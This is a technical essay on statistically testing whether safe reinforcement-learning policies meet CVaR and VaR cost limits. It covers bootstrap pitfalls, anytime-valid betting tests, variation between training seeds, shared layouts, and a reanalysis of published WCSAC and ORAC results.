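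For heavy-tailed costs, Prashanth and colleagues assume a known limit on a moment of the distribution, such as the mean squared cost. Their estimator ignores costs above a cutoff that rises during the test. If the assumed root-mean-square cost is 50 and δ = 0.05, the estimator ignores a cost of 200 in any of the first 47 episodes. This stabilises the estimate but discards the most worrying observations in a safety test. The result also depends on the assumed limit being correct.

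A moment assumption can by itself imply that a policy passes. CVaR is at most the root-mean-square cost divided by √α, so at α = 0.1, a policy assumed to have a root-mean-square cost of at most 7.9 must have a CVaR within the limit of 25.

A maximum cost is easier to defend if the system enforces it. Suppose a supervisor program ends the episode as soon as its cost reaches 50. The largest possible cost is then 50 instead of 1,000, and 59 zero-cost episodes are enough to pass a CVaR limit of 25 at α = 0.1. The deployed system must have the same shut-off, and stopping must be safe, which it may not be for a moving vehicle.

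### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap doesn't require knowing the largest possible cost or making explicit assumptions about the tail. From the n observed costs, a program draws n costs at random with replacement and calculates their CVaR. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the 95th percentile of the results as an upper bound. The method is easy to apply and works reasonably well when the sample contains many tail episodes.

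When the test includes few tail episodes, the bootstrap upper bound on CVaR is often too low. A resample can't contain a cost higher than the highest observed one, so the bootstrap doesn't account for worse episodes that the test missed. The resampled estimates also share the CVaR estimate's downward bias.

For the policy with one costly episode in 200, 61 percent of 100-episode tests contain no costly episode. Every bootstrap resample of such a test has a CVaR of zero, so the supposed 95 percent upper bound is above the true CVaR of 50 in only 39 percent of tests.

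The problem also affects smoother distributions. In the earlier exponential example, with 100 episodes and α = 0.01, the bootstrap upper bound is the highest observed cost. It reaches the true CVaR of 280 in only 31 percent of tests. More resamples don't help, because they reuse the same 100 episodes.

A bootstrap interval is still useful for describing the uncertainty in a CVaR estimate from, say, 1,000 episodes with many in the tail. It isn't a guarantee, and a report that uses it to conclude that a policy passes should also give the number of tail episodes and the highest cost.

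### Checking results while episodes accumulate

The bounds so far assume that the researcher fixed the number of episodes in advance. Checking the result after each batch and stopping once the policy passes makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a researcher runs the exact VaR test after 29, 46, 61, 76 and 89 episodes, which are the smallest samples that allow 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceedances at α = 0.1. A policy with an exceedance rate just above 10 percent then has about an 11 percent chance of passing at some point, instead of 5 percent. More checks would increase the chance further.

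One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the planned checks. With five checks at 1 percent each, the total chance of a false pass is at most 5 percent, but a policy with no exceedances now needs 44 episodes to pass.

Anytime-valid tests stay valid even if the researcher checks the result after every episode. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) describes one based on betting. For a VaR limit at α = 0.1, the researcher starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the exceedance rate is below 10 percent. An episode within budget might multiply the money by 1.056, and one over budget might halve it. If the true rate is 10 percent or higher, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. The policy can therefore pass as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

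With these stakes, a policy passes after 56 episodes if none is over budget, and each exceedance adds about 14 episodes. After 100 episodes, it passes with up to three exceedances, while the fixed-size test allows four. A policy with a true exceedance rate of 2 percent needs about 80 episodes on average to pass, and one with a rate of 5 percent needs about 180.

Larger bets let very safe policies pass sooner but lose more after an exceedance. With the largest possible bet, 29 episodes within budget are enough, as in the exact test, but a single exceedance reduces the wealth to zero. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) adapts the bets to a fixed maximum number of samples, which suits tests where simulation is limited.

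*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops this approach for averages of any bounded quantity, so it also works for CVaR. At α = 0.1, a mean cost of 2.5 or less guarantees a CVaR within 25. The researcher can bet that the mean is this low, with the money multiplied by 1 + 0.001 × (2.5 − C) after an episode with cost C. If every episode has zero cost, the policy passes after 1,200 episodes. If 2 percent of episodes cost 100 and the rest cost zero, passing takes about 7,600 episodes on average, far fewer than with the other methods above.

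This bet can't pass a policy with a mean cost above 2.5, even if its CVaR is within budget. For such a policy, the researcher can choose a threshold t below the budget in advance, then replace C with max(C − t, 0) and 2.5 with α × (25 − t). A threshold near the policy's VaR is usually best.

Showing that a policy fails requires evidence that holds for every possible VaR, because the true VaR is unknown. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) handles this problem in finance, where CVaR is also called expected shortfall. Its test keeps a running total of the bets for each candidate VaR and uses the smallest total.

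### Testing many checkpoints

Testing several policies creates a similar problem. If 20 checkpoints from a training run are all slightly over the limit and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

Choosing one checkpoint and then testing only that one on fresh episodes solves both this problem and the selection bias described earlier. The test then needs no correction for the number of checkpoints, but if the chosen checkpoint doesn't pass and the researcher tries another, that is a second test. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* fixes a candidate policy before collecting the validation episodes. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) also draws its test episodes independently of training and model selection.

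A researcher who wants a verdict on all 20 checkpoints can apply a Bonferroni correction, testing each at 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The correction remains valid even if the checkpoints are tested on the same layouts and their results are correlated. For the VaR test at α = 0.1 with no exceedances, it raises the number of episodes required per checkpoint from 29 to 57. For a CVaR limit of 25 with all costs zero, the number rises from about 1,200 to about 2,400.

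Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the allowed error among candidates. The researcher puts the candidates in order beforehand, tests each at the full 5 percent and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. Haroon and Fleming compared this method with Bonferroni on 12 thresholds for selecting recorded episodes as training data, aiming to keep the share of over-budget episodes below a limit. On PointGoal1, fixed-sequence testing approved a threshold in 65 percent of repeated trials, compared with 30 percent for Bonferroni. Checkpoints may lack the natural order these thresholds had, from strictest to loosest, and one bad checkpoint early in the sequence would end the test.

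If a policy must pass a separate test for each cost limit, the tests don't need a correction for multiple comparisons. A policy that violates any limit passes that limit's test at most 5 percent of the time, so it passes all of them at most 5 percent of the time. A correction is necessary only if all the reported bounds have to hold simultaneously.

Even a valid test doesn't guarantee that most of the policies that pass are safe. If a laboratory tests 100 policies that are all just over the limit, about five may pass, all of them wrongly. Haroon and Fleming's procedure similarly approved a selection of recordings in only 283 of 6,000 PointGoal2 trials, within its permitted error rate of 10 percent, but all 283 selections exceeded the limit. On PointGoal1, where the procedure approved a selection in most trials, only about 7 percent of approvals were wrong. A report on a policy that passed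 should therefore state how many others the researchers tested and how many of those passed.

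## Differences between training runs

GS and colleagues ran 10,000 evaluation episodes in each test setting, enough for a tight bound on a policy's exceedance rate. But they trained only one policy for each combination of algorithm and task, so their results apply only to those policies. Training with another seed might have produced a much safer or more dangerous policy.

Differences between seeds can be large. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, ten PPO-Lagrangian policies each drove 50 evaluation episodes on the hardest version of a simulated driving task. The share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the budget had a standard deviation of 12.2 percentage points across the ten policies. Chance differences between episodes can't explain all of this spread, because a share measured on 50 episodes has a standard error of at most 7.1 points. The true shares probably have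 a standard deviation of at least about 10 points. The paper therefore bases its uncertainty estimates on training seeds rather than individual episodes.

### Why more episodes can't replace more runs

Suppose a researcher trains S policies from different seeds and runs n independent episodes of each. Write σ for the standard deviation of the true CVaR across policies, and v/n for the squared standard error of one policy's CVaR estimate. Then:

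variance of the average CVaR = σ²/S + v/(S × n)

The same formula holds for mean cost, with v as the variance of cost between episodes of one policy. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives a version with an extra term for differences between environments. More episodes shrink only the second term. The first term sets a minimum that only more training runs can lower, as Knopov and Shvai (2026) point out in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*.

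The next table uses the earlier exponential example at α = 0.1, where one policy's CVaR estimate has a standard error of 22 after 100 episodes. It also uses an assumed standard deviation of 20 for the true CVaR across policies.

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error of the average CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 17 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 12 |
| 3 | unlimited | 11.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 6.7 |
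| 30 | 100 | 5.4 |

Ten runs with 100 episodes each give a more precise average than three runs with unlimited episodes.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of simulator steps between training and evaluation. The error is smallest when n = √[(v/σ²) × (training steps per run / steps per episode)]. With a million training steps per run and 1,000 steps per episode, n is about 345 episodes per run in the example. If the policies differ more, with σ = 50, n falls to about 140. Evaluation steps take less compute than training steps, so the best n is somewhat higher in practice. A researcher who wants to judge each policy, not just estimate the average, will usually need more episodes.

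The standard deviation that papers report across runs includes both the differences between policies and the noise between episodes, because the variance of the per-run estimates is σ² + v/n. In the example, estimates from 100 episodes would have a standard deviation of about 30, although the standard deviation between the policies themselves is only 20. As a result, Knopov and Shvai note, treating each run's estimate as a single observation automatically accounts for the noise between episodes too.

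### Run-by-run results on the velocity tasks

Tetteh and Fleming's tables give the average and standard deviation of the per-run CVaR values, and a plot shows the individual runs. Most table entries come from three runs, so readers can often recover the individual values almost exactly. Three numbers with a known average and standard deviation have only one degree of freedom left, and episode costs on these tasks must lie between 0 and 1,000. For example, SAC-Lagrangian's 97 ± 137 on Hopper can only come from one run at about 290 and two runs at 2 or less.

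The table below shows this calculation for the results of Tetteh and Fleming, who divide by the number of runs when they calculate the standard deviation. In the table, WCSAC is their own implementation, which uses a Gaussian cost critic and a fixed penalty weight.

| Agent | Task | Runs | CVaR, average ± SD | Individual runs | Runs within budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OQ-SAC | Walker2d | 5 | 10.7 ± 10.1 | one at 28.3, four at about 16 or less | 4 |
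| WCSAC | Walker2d | 3 | 34.3 ± 21.8 | one at 3–19, one at 19–50, one at 50–65 | 1 or 2 |
| WCSAC | Hopper | 3 | 179.8 ± 165.7 | one at 0–63, one at 63–140, one at 400–414 | 0 or 1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | HalfCheetah | 3 | 597 ± 425 | one at about 10 or less, two at 780–1,000 | 1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Hopper | 3 | 97 ± 137 | two at 2 or less, one at about 290 | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Hopper | 3 | 18 ± 18 | two below 14, one at about 43 | 2 |
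| PPO-Lagrangian | Ant | 3 | 15 ± 8 | two below 18, one at 25–27.5 | 2 |

The three SAC-Lagrangian policies on HalfCheetah have an average CVaR of 597, but none has a CVaR near that value. One is well within budget, while the other two exceed the speed limit most of the time in their worst episodes. On Hopper, the same algorithm produced two policies with almost no cost in the tail and one far over budget, so the average again isn't close to the CVaR of any policy.

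A method's average cost can also be within budget when one of its runs is not. PPO-Lagrangian's averages on Hopper and Ant are both within budget, but Tetteh and Fleming state that it exceeded the limit on at least one seed in every velocity task. The Hopper failure is clear. On Ant, the highest run can't have been above about 27.5, so it may have failed only because of noise in its ten-episode estimate. Noise may also be the only reason the OQ-SAC run at 28.3 failed.

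The runs agree much more closely on the four navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming report three runs for each of 12 combinations of method and task, and in 11 of these combinations every run must have been over budget. The exception is OQ-SAC on PointPush1 (204 ± 139), where one of the three runs could have passed. Three runs is a small sample, but a method that exceeds the budget several times over in all three is unlikely to pass in most runs.

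### Average, pooled value or share of passing runs

The same data can pass or fail a cost bound depending on how the researcher summarizes the training runs. Suppose the budget is 25, and every episode costs 0 under the policy from one run and 50 under the policy from another. The per-run CVaRs are 0 and 50, so their average is 25, which just meets the budget. If the researcher instead pools 100 episodes from each policy, the worst 20 of the 200 episodes all cost 50, so the pooled CVaR at α = 0.1 is 50, twice the budget. The share of runs that pass is one half.

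When every run has the same number of episodes, the pooled CVaR is never below the average per-run CVaR. The proof is short if αn is a whole number:

1. The average per-run CVaR takes the αn highest costs from each of the S runs. It is therefore the average of S × αn costs from the pool.
2. The pooled CVaR is the average of the S × αn highest costs in the whole pool.
3. No set of that size can have a higher average than the highest costs, so the pooled value is at least as large.

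If αn isn't a whole number, the same argument works with one episode per run given fractional weight. The two values are equal only if no episode outside one run's tail has a higher cost than an episode inside another run's tail.

The pooled CVaR can be higher than the CVaR of every individual run. Suppose one policy costs 48 in five of 100 episodes and zero in the rest, and another costs 20 in all 100 of its episodes. Their CVaRs are 24 and 20, so both pass. The worst 20 episodes of the pool are the five that cost 48 and 15 that cost 20. These average 27, so the pool fails.

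With ten runs or fewer at α = 0.1, a single bad run can supply every episode in the pooled tail. For SAC-Lagrangian on Hopper, for example, the published table gives an average per-run CVaR of 97, and the mean cost over the three runs is 70. Nearly all of that cost must come from the one bad run, so its mean cost is about 210. The worst 30 of the 300 pooled episodes must then average between about 205 and 290, at least twice the published CVaR.

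The average per-run CVaR is useful for comparing the typical tails of two algorithms. The pooled value is right for a company that trains a separate policy for each robot in a fleet and counts the worst episodes across the whole fleet. Someone who plans to train one policy can use the share of passing runs to estimate how likely it is to be acceptable. For a policy that already exists, its own CVaR is the relevant figure, and none of these summaries is needed.

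*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports both the share of safe episodes across all ten seeds and the lowest share for any one seed. This combination is useful because the lowest share reveals a single bad policy that might not be noticeable in the overall share. The risk-across-runs metric of Chan and colleagues has a similar purpose, but with ten runs or fewer and α = 0.1, it equals the worst run's result.

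The interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest, is a poor choice here. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* because outliers hardly affect it, which makes comparisons of ordinary performance more stable. In a safety test, however, the outliers may be the policies that matter most. If eight of ten runs have a CVaR of 5 and two have a CVaR of 300, the interquartile mean is 5. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same objection for DQN, a standard RL algorithm that occasionally produced agents that failed catastrophically on simple tasks. The paper argues that removing those agents only hides the algorithm's shortcomings.

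### The rule "safe on every run"

Tetteh and Fleming's rule that every seed must pass is strict about individual failures, but with three runs it says little about the next one. An algorithm whose policies pass only 37 percent of the time would still produce three passes out of three in 5 percent of experiments. Three passes therefore support only a pass rate above about 37 percent at 95 percent confidence. The binomial calculation used earlier for over-budget episodes gives the corresponding figures for other results:

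| Runs that pass | Lower 95 percent bound on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |

On Walker2d, OQ-SAC passes in four of five runs and fails the rule, while SAC-Lagrangian passes in all three of its runs and satisfies it. Yet the evidence for the two methods is almost equally weak, because the lower bounds on their pass rates are 34 and 37 percent. If Tetteh and Fleming had stopped after three OQ-SAC runs, there would have been a 40 percent chance of missing the failing run and counting OQ-SAC as safe.

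Researchers can train more seeds when each run takes little compute. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained 50 seeds for each variant of its agent. When all 50 succeeded, the 95 percent interval for a new seed's chance of success was 92.9 to 100 percent. The interval is two-sided, which makes its lower end slightly more conservative than in the table above.

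A small set of training runs can easily miss a rare failure. In one example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, about 5 percent of DQN's training runs performed very badly. At that rate, a set of ten runs has about a 60 percent chance of including no such failure, and a set of three has about an 86 percent chance. The only remedy the paper offers is to train more agents. It suggests reporting variation between agents with tolerance intervals, which cover a stated share of future runs with a stated confidence. The simplest version uses the highest per-run value as the upper limit. At 95 percent confidence, that limit covers at least 37 percent of future runs when it is based on three runs, and covering at least 90 percent takes 29 runs.

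The every-run rule also becomes harder to satisfy as researchers add runs. If an algorithm has a 90 percent chance of producing a passing policy in each run, it has a 73 percent chance of passing all three runs in a three-run experiment, but only a 35 percent chance of passing all ten in a ten-run experiment. A laboratory that trains more seeds is therefore more likely to have to call its method unsafe, even though it has better evidence.

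Noise in the episode costs makes this worse. If three copies of the earlier two-outcome policy, which has a true CVaR of 20, each take a 100-episode test, all three pass only about 31 percent of the time. With ten copies, all pass about 2 percent of the time. With 1,000 episodes per policy, all three pass about 70 percent of the time, and all ten pass just over 30 percent of the time.

A fairer rule fixes the required pass rate in advance and allows for some failures. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 70 percent of runs pass, a researcher needs nine passes in nine runs, or 13 in 14. This pass rate depends on the test used for each run, so if the test was a 100-episode point estimate, some of the passing policies may still be unsafe. Using an upper confidence bound for each run avoids this problem, but at α = 0.1 it requires far more than 100 episodes per run.

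### Resampling runs and then episodes

To put an interval around an average CVaR, a bootstrap has to reproduce both kinds of variation. The usual method has two levels:

1. Draw S runs at random, with replacement, from the S training runs.
2. For each run drawn, draw n of its episodes with replacement and calculate their CVaR.
3. Average the S values.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, then take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as a 95 percent interval.

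For a pooled CVaR, step 3 combines the drawn episodes and calculates a single value.

Treating all episodes as independent leaves out most of the uncertainty caused by differences between runs. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* shows that, for an average, this mistake divides the between-run variance by the total number of episodes instead of the number of runs. With three runs of 100 episodes each and a between-run variance of 400, the between-run contribution to the variance of the average is then calculated as 1.3 instead of 133.

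Knopov and Shvai measured the effect in simulations comparing two methods of training image classifiers. When differences between runs were large, 95 percent intervals built by resampling only the test images contained the true difference between the methods about 53 percent of the time, and adding runs didn't help. Two-level intervals contained it about 84 percent of the time with two runs per method and 94 to 95 percent with five to eight.

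The shortfall with few runs arises because resampling S values understates the variance of their average by a factor of (S − 1)/S, so with three runs the bootstrap variance is a third too small. Tetteh and Fleming's standard deviations are too small for the same reason, because they divide by the number of runs rather than by one less. For WCSAC on Hopper, dividing by two instead of three raises the standard deviation from 166 to 203. A 95 percent interval based on Student's t-distribution, which allows for the small number of runs, is then 180 ± 504. This interval assumes roughly bell-shaped data and extends below zero, although costs cannot be negative, but it gives an idea of how little can be learned about the algorithm's average from three such different runs.

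With three runs, the bootstrap also has very few distinct outcomes. Of the 27 equally likely ways to draw the runs, one picks the worst run three times. Since 1/27 is more than 2.5 percent, the upper end of the interval is close to the CVaR of the worst run, which is about 290 for SAC-Lagrangian on Hopper. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) uses the two-level method with three seeds to compare ways of training language-model agents, and warns that its intervals have only approximate coverage for this reason.

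The opposite problem arises when three runs happen to agree. Resampling them gives a narrow interval that doesn't reflect how much other runs could differ. Tomilin and colleagues trained 20 seeds per algorithm on eight safe RL tasks. On two of the tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs had agreed by chance and the other 17 gave different results.

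### How many runs researchers recommend

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues tested bootstrap intervals on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, using 200 runs of one algorithm to approximate the true score. The intervals were too narrow with three runs per game, but with about ten they contained the true score roughly as often as they should. However, each interval combined all 26 games, so even three runs per game supplied 78 scores. They warn that the bootstrap is less useful for a single task with few runs, which is the case for a CVaR measured on three Hopper policies.

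Later work suggests that more runs are needed. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) used about 334,000 runs of each combination of eight algorithms and 14 tasks to simulate true performance. The bootstrap intervals became reliable at 10, 50 or 100 runs per combination, depending on how the researchers weighted the tasks and the baseline algorithms. They conclude that rigorous benchmarking often requires too much computation to be practical. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* says that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few if results are heavily skewed.

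In safe RL experiments, Tomilin and colleagues measured the half-width of the 95 percent interval as a percentage of the average score, combining reward and mean cost. It fell from about 90 percent with two seeds to 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. They chose ten seeds for their main experiments, which gave a half-width of about 5 percent on the easiest tasks and 30 percent on the hardest.

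None of these studies measured how the CVaR of episode cost varies between runs. Tetteh and Fleming's results suggest that its distribution can be very skewed, with most runs near zero and a few in the hundreds, so recommended numbers of runs based on average return are probably too low for tail cost. Ten runs look like a sensible minimum for claims about an algorithm, although they won't reliably reveal a failure that affects one run in 20.

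Publishing a fixed list of training seeds makes an experiment easier to repeat, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, a fixed list doesn't show how the algorithm would perform with different seeds. The list may also happen to favour one algorithm.

### When every run faces the same layouts

The calculations so far assume that each policy gets its own random episodes, but Tetteh and Fleming tested all their policies on the same 100 layouts for each navigation task. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) also tests all its RL policies on a shared set of 100 reset seeds. Because the seeds match, it can compare policies episode by episode, which removes much of the noise from some layouts being harder than others.

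For a claim about an algorithm's safety, the match is less helpful. Three policies on 100 shared layouts produce 300 episodes but sample only 100 layouts. In a simple model, each episode cost is the sum of a run effect, a layout effect and a remainder specific to that run and layout. The variance of the overall mean cost is then:

σ_run²/S + σ_layout²/n + σ_rest²/(S × n)

When runs share layouts, the layout term doesn't shrink as the number of runs, S, grows. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 for runs, 30 for layouts and 40 for the remainder. With three runs and 100 layouts per run, the standard error is 6.9 if the runs share layouts and 6.5 if each run gets its own, so sharing makes little difference. With 30 runs, it is 3.6 for shared layouts and 2.0 for separate ones.

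Sharing layouts can have a much larger effect on the every-run rule. Suppose 4 percent of layouts cost 100 for any policy the algorithm produces, and all others cost zero. Every policy then has a true CVaR of 40 and should fail. If three policies are tested on separate sets of 100 layouts, all three pass by luck only about 1 percent of the time. If they are tested on the same 100 layouts, their results are identical, and all three pass 23 percent of the time. This is an extreme case, since policies from different seeds usually do badly on somewhat different layouts, but any overlap makes agreement between runs weaker evidence.

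Knopov and Shvai show that if the layouts are fixed and the training runs are independent of them, the results of the runs are still independent of each other. The variation between runs then correctly measures how much policies differ on those layouts, and three passes out of three still support a pass rate above 37 percent on them. The result may not carry over to new layouts, and more training runs won't show whether it does.

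When runs share layouts, a bootstrap has to resample runs and layouts independently. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) arranges the costs in a table with one row per run and one column per layout, draws rows and columns with replacement, and keeps the costs where the drawn rows and columns meet. If a hard layout is drawn twice, it counts twice for every run. The ordinary two-level bootstrap would draw layouts separately for each run, ignoring that the runs share them.

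No bootstrap is exact for data of this kind. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof of this by Peter McCullagh, who also showed that drawing rows and columns independently slightly overstates the variance of a mean in large tables. Knopov and Shvai found that the intervals were clearly too wide when most of the variation was specific to individual run-item pairs. The intervals were again too narrow when there were few runs with large differences between them. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) reports such an interval for three seeds tested on the same eight tasks, but says it doesn't rely on the result.

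Tasks should stay fixed when results are resampled, because benchmark designers choose them by hand. PointGoal1 and Hopper are not random draws from a larger population of tasks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) makes this argument for a benchmark of software agents, keeping the list of apps fixed and resampling the scenarios, environment settings and repeated attempts within each app. Safety-Gymnasium generates its layouts at random, so a researcher can resample them or draw more. Giving each run its own reset seeds requires no extra computation and removes the dependence between runs. If the aim is also to compare algorithms, run k of each algorithm can share one set of layouts, with a different set for each k.

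## What published tests of CVaR-trained agents show

Apart from Tetteh and Fleming's tests of OQ-SAC, few studies of CVaR-trained agents measure the CVaR of complete episodes after training. The table below shows results from three that do: Yang and colleagues' 2021 paper introducing WCSAC, their 2022 study adding a version with a quantile critic, and *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced ORAC.

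Each row gives CVaR at the α used in training. The last column gives CVaR at the same α for an agent trained to limit only its mean cost. That agent is SAC-Lagrangian in the 2021 and ORAC rows, and the quantile version of WCSAC trained at α = 1 in the 2022 rows. CityLearn simulates a building with random power cuts. Its cost measures how far the indoor temperature is from the target, and the budget allows one degree for each of 720 steps.

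| Agent | Task | Budget | α | Runs × episodes | Mean cost | CVaR | CVaR of mean-limited agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC, Gaussian critic (2021) | StaticEnv | 15 | 0.1 | 3 × 100 | 1.4 | 14.3 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, quantile critic (2022) | StaticEnv | 8 | 0.5 | 10 × 100 | 5.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| WCSAC, quantile critic (2022) | PointGoal | 25 | 0.5 | 10 × 100 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 28.7 |
| WCSAC, quantile critic (2022) | CarButton | 25 | 0.5 | 10 × 100 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 32.3 |
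| ORAC | PointGoal1 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 × 100 | 4.9 | 8.9 ± 1.5 | 25.4 ± 6.4 |
| ORAC | PointGoal1 | 10 | 0.25 | 10 × 100 | 3.9 | 10.0 ± 2.9 | 31.0 ± 6.9 |
| ORAC | PointButton1 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 × 100 | 5.4 | 9.6 ± 3.5 | 29.4 ± 6.3 |
| ORAC | PointButton1 | 10 | 0.25 | 10 × 100 | 4.7 | 12.7 ± 4.7 | 36.1 ± 8.6 |
| ORAC | CityLearn | 720 | 0.05 | 10 runs | 629.6 | 702.8 ± 25.9 | 861.2 ± 27.0 |

Eight of the nine CVaR-trained results are between 80 and 100 percent of the budget, and the ninth is above it. Successful training tends to bring policies close to the budget because, when the estimated CVaR is below it, the penalty weight falls and the agent takes more risk to earn more reward. A policy just inside its limit is the hardest kind to test, since a small error can change whether it passes.

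### Margins of a few steps

In the 2021 study, Yang and colleagues trained three WCSAC policies for three million steps each on StaticEnv, the map with one fixed hazard. They ran each policy for 100 episodes and calculated CVaR over all 300, so at α = 0.1 it is the average cost of the worst 30 episodes. A CVaR of 14.3 means those 30 episodes had a total cost of about 429, while the budget of 15 allows 450. About 21 more violating steps in 300 episodes would have pushed the CVaR over the budget.

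The other 270 episodes had almost no cost. Since the mean is printed as 1.4, the total for all 300 episodes is at most 434 steps, of which at most six fall outside the worst 30 episodes. An over-budget episode has a cost of at least 16, so at most 26 of the 300 were over budget, and the pooled VaR is well within the limit. Whether the CVaR is within the limit is much less certain. If the costs in the tail follow an exponential distribution, the standard error is about 3.6, five times the margin of 0.7.

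The pooled figure also doesn't show which policies passed. The average per-run CVaR can't be higher than the pooled value, so the three policies can't all have exceeded 15, but two could have. In the most extreme case, nearly all the cost came from ten episodes of one policy, which would then have a CVaR of about 43.

The 2022 study pools 1,000 episodes from ten runs of each agent, so at α = 0.5 CVaR is the average of the worst 500. On PointGoal, those 500 episodes had a total cost of 11,300, against a budget of 12,500. The margin of 1,200 steps is larger than in the first study, but two episodes in which the robot is stuck in a hazard for a little over 600 steps each would use it up. On StaticEnv, a single episode with a cost of about 420 would use up the margin. Yang and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for these results, so readers can't tell how many of the ten policies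 passed.

The navigation tests in the table ran 100 episodes per policy. That is too few to show with 95 percent confidence that an individual policy meets its CVaR limit, if the only assumption is a maximum cost. Even the most lenient limit, a budget of 2.5 percent of the episode length at α = 0.5, requires 239 episodes without any cost.

### How many ORAC policies are within budget

The ORAC results are more informative about individual policies because they include a spread, although *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* doesn't define the ± in its tables. The ± can't be the standard deviation between episodes. On PointButton1 at α = 0.5, the better half of ORAC's episodes had an average cost of 1.2 and the worse half 9.6, so the standard deviation must be at least 4.2, but the table gives the mean cost as 5.4 ± 2.1.

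The ± figures are also unlikely to be standard errors over runs. In another table in the same paper, the CVaR for one set of four runs is 26.1 ± 28.2, and the standard error of nonnegative numbers can't be larger than their mean. The figures are therefore probably standard deviations between runs.

On this reading, ORAC's average CVaR on PointButton1 at α = 0.5 has a 95 percent interval of about 7.1 to 12.1, which includes the budget of 10. If the per-run values are roughly normally distributed, about 45 percent of runs exceed the budget. Some of the spread is noise from testing each policy on only 100 episodes, but removing it would hardly change this percentage because the average is close to the budget.

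The same calculation gives 75 percent for WCSAC, whose CVaR is 11.9 ± 2.8. The paper concludes that ORAC satisfies the constraint at this level and WCSAC doesn't, which is true of the two averages. But the difference of 2.3 has a standard error of about 1.4, so ten runs of each agent don't establish that ORAC has the lower CVaR on this task.

ORAC does better on PointGoal1 at α = 0.5, where about 23 percent of runs would exceed the budget. At α = 0.25 its average cost equals the budget, so about half of runs would exceed it. On CityLearn an estimated 25 percent would, and the interval for the average, 684 to 721, just includes the budget of 720.

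The PointButton1 result also depends on ORAC's settings. The researchers varied how optimistically the agent explores and how many cost critics it has, with four runs for each alternative. Of the eight settings at α = 0.5, six had an average CVaR above 10. The setting used in the main experiments had the lowest, 9.6, and the other seven averaged 12.6. If the researchers chose that setting after seeing these results, 9.6 probably underestimates its CVaR, as happens when someone picks the checkpoint with the lowest estimate.

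The long path through the guarded maze always costs 4, so it satisfies the CVaR limit of 5 and there is no need to estimate CVaR. The researchers trained ten runs of each agent at α = 0.05. With a guard in 15 percent of episodes, all ten ORAC runs and six WCSAC runs learned the long path. With a guard in 10 percent of episodes, eight ORAC runs and three WCSAC runs learned it. SAC-Lagrangian always learned the short path, which exceeds the CVaR limit.

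These figures measure how often agents found the intended route, not whether they stayed within the cost limit. The paper describes WCSAC agents that got stuck and took neither path. Such an agent never reaches the goal, but it meets the CVaR limit because it avoids both squares that incur a cost. The maze results are good evidence that ORAC explores better, but they don't show that WCSAC was less safe.

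### An unusually narrow spread of costs

At α = 0.5, CVaR is the average cost of the higher-cost half of the episodes, so the lower-cost half averages 2 × mean − CVaR. For the quantile version of WCSAC on PointGoal, the 500 lower-cost episodes averaged 2 × 20.8 − 22.6 = 19.0, and the 500 higher-cost episodes averaged 22.6. The corresponding averages are 11.8 and 20.1 on CarButton, and 3.0 and 7.2 on StaticEnv.

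WCSAC's gap between the better and worse halves of episodes on PointGoal is surprisingly small for a task in which the layout changes every episode. In ORAC's test on PointGoal1, by contrast, the two halves averaged 0.9 and 8.9. At most 8 percent of all WCSAC episodes can have had zero cost, because no episode in the better half can have a cost above 22.6, the average of the worse half.

If the figures are right, the narrow spread also limits how bad the more extreme tail can be. The CVaR at α = 0.1 must be between 22.6 and 37. It reaches 37 if 400 of the worst 500 episodes cost 19.0 each and the other 100 account for the rest. If only the CVaR at α = 0.5 were known, and not the mean, the upper limit would be 113.

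The 2022 paper includes histograms of the same episodes, and Yang and colleagues' description of them agrees with the table for one agent but not for another. They write that the quantile version trained at α = 0.5 had a smaller range of costs than the other WCSAC agents and that its costs were mostly within budget. This agrees with the table, which implies that at least 74 percent of that agent's PointGoal episodes were within budget.

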